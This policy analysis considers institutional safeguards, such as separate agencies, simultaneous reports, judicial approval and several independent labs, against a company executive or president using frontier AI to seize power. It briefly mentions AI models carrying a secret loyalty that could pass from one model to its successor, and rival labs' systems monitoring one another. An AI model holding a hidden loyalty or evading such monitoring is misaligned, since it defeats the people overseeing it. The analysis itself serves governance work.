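### Separating the inspector from the customer

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A similar division for AI would keep the department that buys a lab's models from inspecting the lab, and keep the inspectors from deciding on punishment. A lab executive would then have to win over more than one agency, and an official who wanted a favour from the lab would have less to offer it or threaten it with.

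The current federal arrangement, under Executive Order 14409, has the NSA both help set the hacking benchmark and judge models against it, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department and is itself a customer. A memo published in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) warns that nobody outside the process could catch the agency's mistakes.

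The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the testing. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies couldn't become their funders. For each standard, a centre would report that a model exceeded the threshold, didn't exceed it or gave an unclear result. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The memo roughly estimates the first year's cost at $30 million to $75 million, at least three times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

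This would make honest errors easier to find and leave a record if a director ignored a clear result. But the Defense Department would sponsor the research centres and receive their classified reports, so the testers and the NSA would still report to the same superior.

A House bill would give the NSA more power over labs. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require developers to submit certain models to the agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to do this work. Like the voluntary scheme, the review would not cover a model that an executive never released, unless the rules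 also applied to internal use.

Dividing the work between agencies slows it down, because they have to share evidence and may disagree. The president could also order them to cooperate in ways that undid the separation. Dividing the work therefore protects better against a rogue company executive than against a rogue president.

### Opening up Executive Order 14409

The White House kept its framework for reviewing models secret, including parts that have little to do with hacking methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked the president on 9 September to publish it. The signatories accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework only with the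 largest companies could entrench them and help them capture their regulators. They also said Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order provides for neither an unclassified summary to Congress nor a role for the Government Accountability Office. She also points out that it lets an intelligence agency help choose which outside organisations get early access to the strongest models. This matters for power grabs because a president could fill the list with political allies, or a company executive could press for organisations unlikely to challenge him.

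Roughly 100 organisations had such access by August, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The Federation's memo proposes that the government's standards institute write public criteria, at a one-off cost of about $2.5 million. Organisations would have to show that they needed the model to protect critical infrastructure, could keep it secure and would log how they used it.

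De Mooy thinks reviews before release are reasonable in principle, and she would keep the technical tests classified. For decades, export rules have published the thresholds at which a product needs a licence, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping the government's methods secret. She wants the AI framework to:

- publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review;
- let a company release its model when time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power;
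- give the company written reasons and an appeal to a different authority;
- tell the public each year how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

If officials stopped reporting, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they still did not report, the programme could end unless Congress renewed it.

Most of these remedies protect companies and the public from officials. A deadline followed by automatic release stops a president from holding up a model indefinitely to extract a favour, but it doesn't stop an executive from keeping the model to himself. That requires a different deadline. A lab that has used a much stronger model internally for, say, 60 days would have to tell its overseers and show that people outside the executive's circle can use it too.

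Publishing counts is the easiest of these measures. American courts have long published yearly figures on criminal wiretaps without identifying current investigations. A similar count for AI could cover inspections, pauses, refusals of access and any time officials took control of a model. A promise to publish isn't enough, because the Commerce Department's centre has already stopped publishing its test reports. If the labs also had to publish their own counts of government interventions, a mismatch between the two counts would show that somebody was hiding an intervention. A judge could approve a short delay when publication would warn a suspect.

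### Sending the same report to everyone at once

When a report travels up a chain, anyone along the way can hold it back, as happened to the 2019 complaint about President Trump. The alternative is to send identical copies simultaneously to a designated agency, legislators from both parties and an independent auditor. The recipients could compare copies to detect alterations, and anyone trying to suppress the report would have to stop all of them.

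The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described by De Mooy, would offer partial protection. It would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. But the department would still see the report first and could decide that the incident wasn't serious.

Including both parties is useful whichever one controls Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But if one party later controls both Congress and the White House, the minority party's copy will matter most.

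The independent auditor could belong to neither the government nor the lab. The FRONTIER Act, a bill House members were still working on in November, would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, since a secret loyalty might pass from one model to the next at that stage. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed compulsory outside reviews. Like an embedded official, the auditor shouldn't be someone the chief executive can choose or pay.

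This design gives up some secrecy. If each reader has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report within a year, the chance of a leak is about 4 per cent with 4 readers and about 18 per cent with 20. The first report could therefore state only who restricted access to which model, when and on whose authority. It wouldn't need to include anything that would help a rival build the model.

A president could cancel reports he had ordered, but he couldn't repeal a law requiring them. Passing such a law over his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on those figures Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that compulsory incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protection could attract majorities of that size, though he is less sure of this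 than of support for export controls.

### A judge's approval for taking control

In an emergency, the government may need to shut down a lab's model or put its own people in charge of the lab's computers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory kill switches. Shutting down a model is safer than taking it over, because officials don't get to use it. But an official could also shut down every lab's models except those of a friendly lab.

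A judge's approval would mainly constrain the officials. One argument for requiring it in advance comes from 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, but not until 55 days after the seizure. Officials in control of a frontier model could do irreversible harm in that time.

Surveillance law offers a faster procedure. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to the special court within seven days. A similar law for AI could let officials freeze a model immediately for a few days, but forbid them to run, copy or change it until a judge agreed. The judge should also hear from a security-cleared lawyer who argues against the government, because a lab that officials have just raided may not be able to respond in time.

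Federal judges serve for life, and only Congress can remove them, through impeachment. But they know little about AI and would depend heavily on experts. Courts also have no troops, so a president who controlled an automated army might ignore them. Even then, his open refusal to obey a judge would clearly signal to soldiers, officials and the public that he was acting unlawfully.

### Rival labs and allied governments

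Having several independent labs would limit the power of both company and political leaders. One lab's models could check the work of a rival's suspect model, especially in the armed forces, where *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that systems from different developers monitor one another. A president who wanted help from all the labs would have to persuade or threaten each of them.

The labs would also need to avoid depending on the same infrastructure and tools. If they all rented computing power from one company, or all used one lab's AI to write their code, a single plotter might compromise them all. Mergers could slowly remove this protection without anyone intending a power grab, and a government could remove it faster by denying chips or contracts to every lab but one. Keeping several suppliers means paying for repeated security checks, and it may prolong the race between labs.

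Allied governments could act as observers appointed by neither an American company executive nor an American president. They might receive the same short reports as Congress or send inspectors to watch important tests. They couldn't order a lab to stop, but they could alert legislators or publish a warning. However, sharing more information about a model with foreigners gives foreign intelligence services more chances to steal it, and allies that rely on American protection may not want to accuse a president.

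Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as an example of countries sharing such decisions. The United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent, and in July 1945 Britain consented to the bombing of Japan. But the agreement was secret, and most members of Congress didn't know about it when they passed a 1946 law that cut off most nuclear cooperation. Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

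An American president could probably end an AI observer scheme even more quickly. The export order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and a similar order could shut out foreign inspectors. A public treaty would at least make such a move obvious.

### When the executive and the president work together

An alliance between a chief executive and a president would defeat most of the usual checks, because each could protect the other from oversight. The chief executive could supply the model and the staff to run it, and alter the company's records. The president could classify the project, call off federal investigators, pardon federal crimes and restrict rival labs on security grounds. The project might look like an ordinary defence contract to most people involved.

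Events at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 showed how a president can override a company's internal checks. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Lau and colleagues write that Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, and he advises the president on AI, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

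An independent board is one of the main protections against a dangerous chief executive, and this one reversed a public decision within a week. Nvidia isn't a frontier lab, though, and nothing in these accounts suggests that either man was planning a power grab. Democratic senators have promised to investigate why the president intervened.

Plotters in business and government would also have reasons to distrust each other. A president might worry that a company executive's AI was secretly loyal to its maker, while the executive might expect to be arrested once he was no longer useful. This distrust could delay an alliance or break it up quickly, but a struggle between two people who both controlled powerful AI could itself be dangerous.

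Opposition legislators, state prosecutors, rival labs, allied governments and employees willing to speak would be best placed to expose a plot by company and government insiders, because they depend on neither group. They would need to hear about the plot before it was complete. A law could require that they be notified automatically when a lab sharply cut the number of people using its strongest model, dismissed an independent director, ended an audit or received an exemption from reporting. These changes can have innocent explanations, so a notice would lead to questions rather than punishment. If the company executive and the president both concealed a change, an employee or an outside auditor would have to send the notice.

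The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that Congress has written each design into law.

| Design | Rogue company leader | Rogue political leader | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing without operational use | Weak: he keeps the model | Strong if outsiders hold the logs | Weak: he can share the model privately |
| Separate inspectors, enforcers and buyers | Strong | Weak if all answer to the president | Weak |
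| Same report to everyone at once | Strong if the records are accurate | Strong | Moderate: they may falsify the report |
| Court approval for emergency control | Weak: may give him time | Strong if officials obey | Weak: nobody may bring a case |
| Several independent labs and suppliers | Strong | Moderate: he may pressure them all | Moderate: rivals may object |
| Published counts of interventions | Weak | Moderate | Weak: both may publish false figures |
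| Allied governments as observers | Moderate | Moderate until he expels them | Moderate: expulsion is itself a warning |
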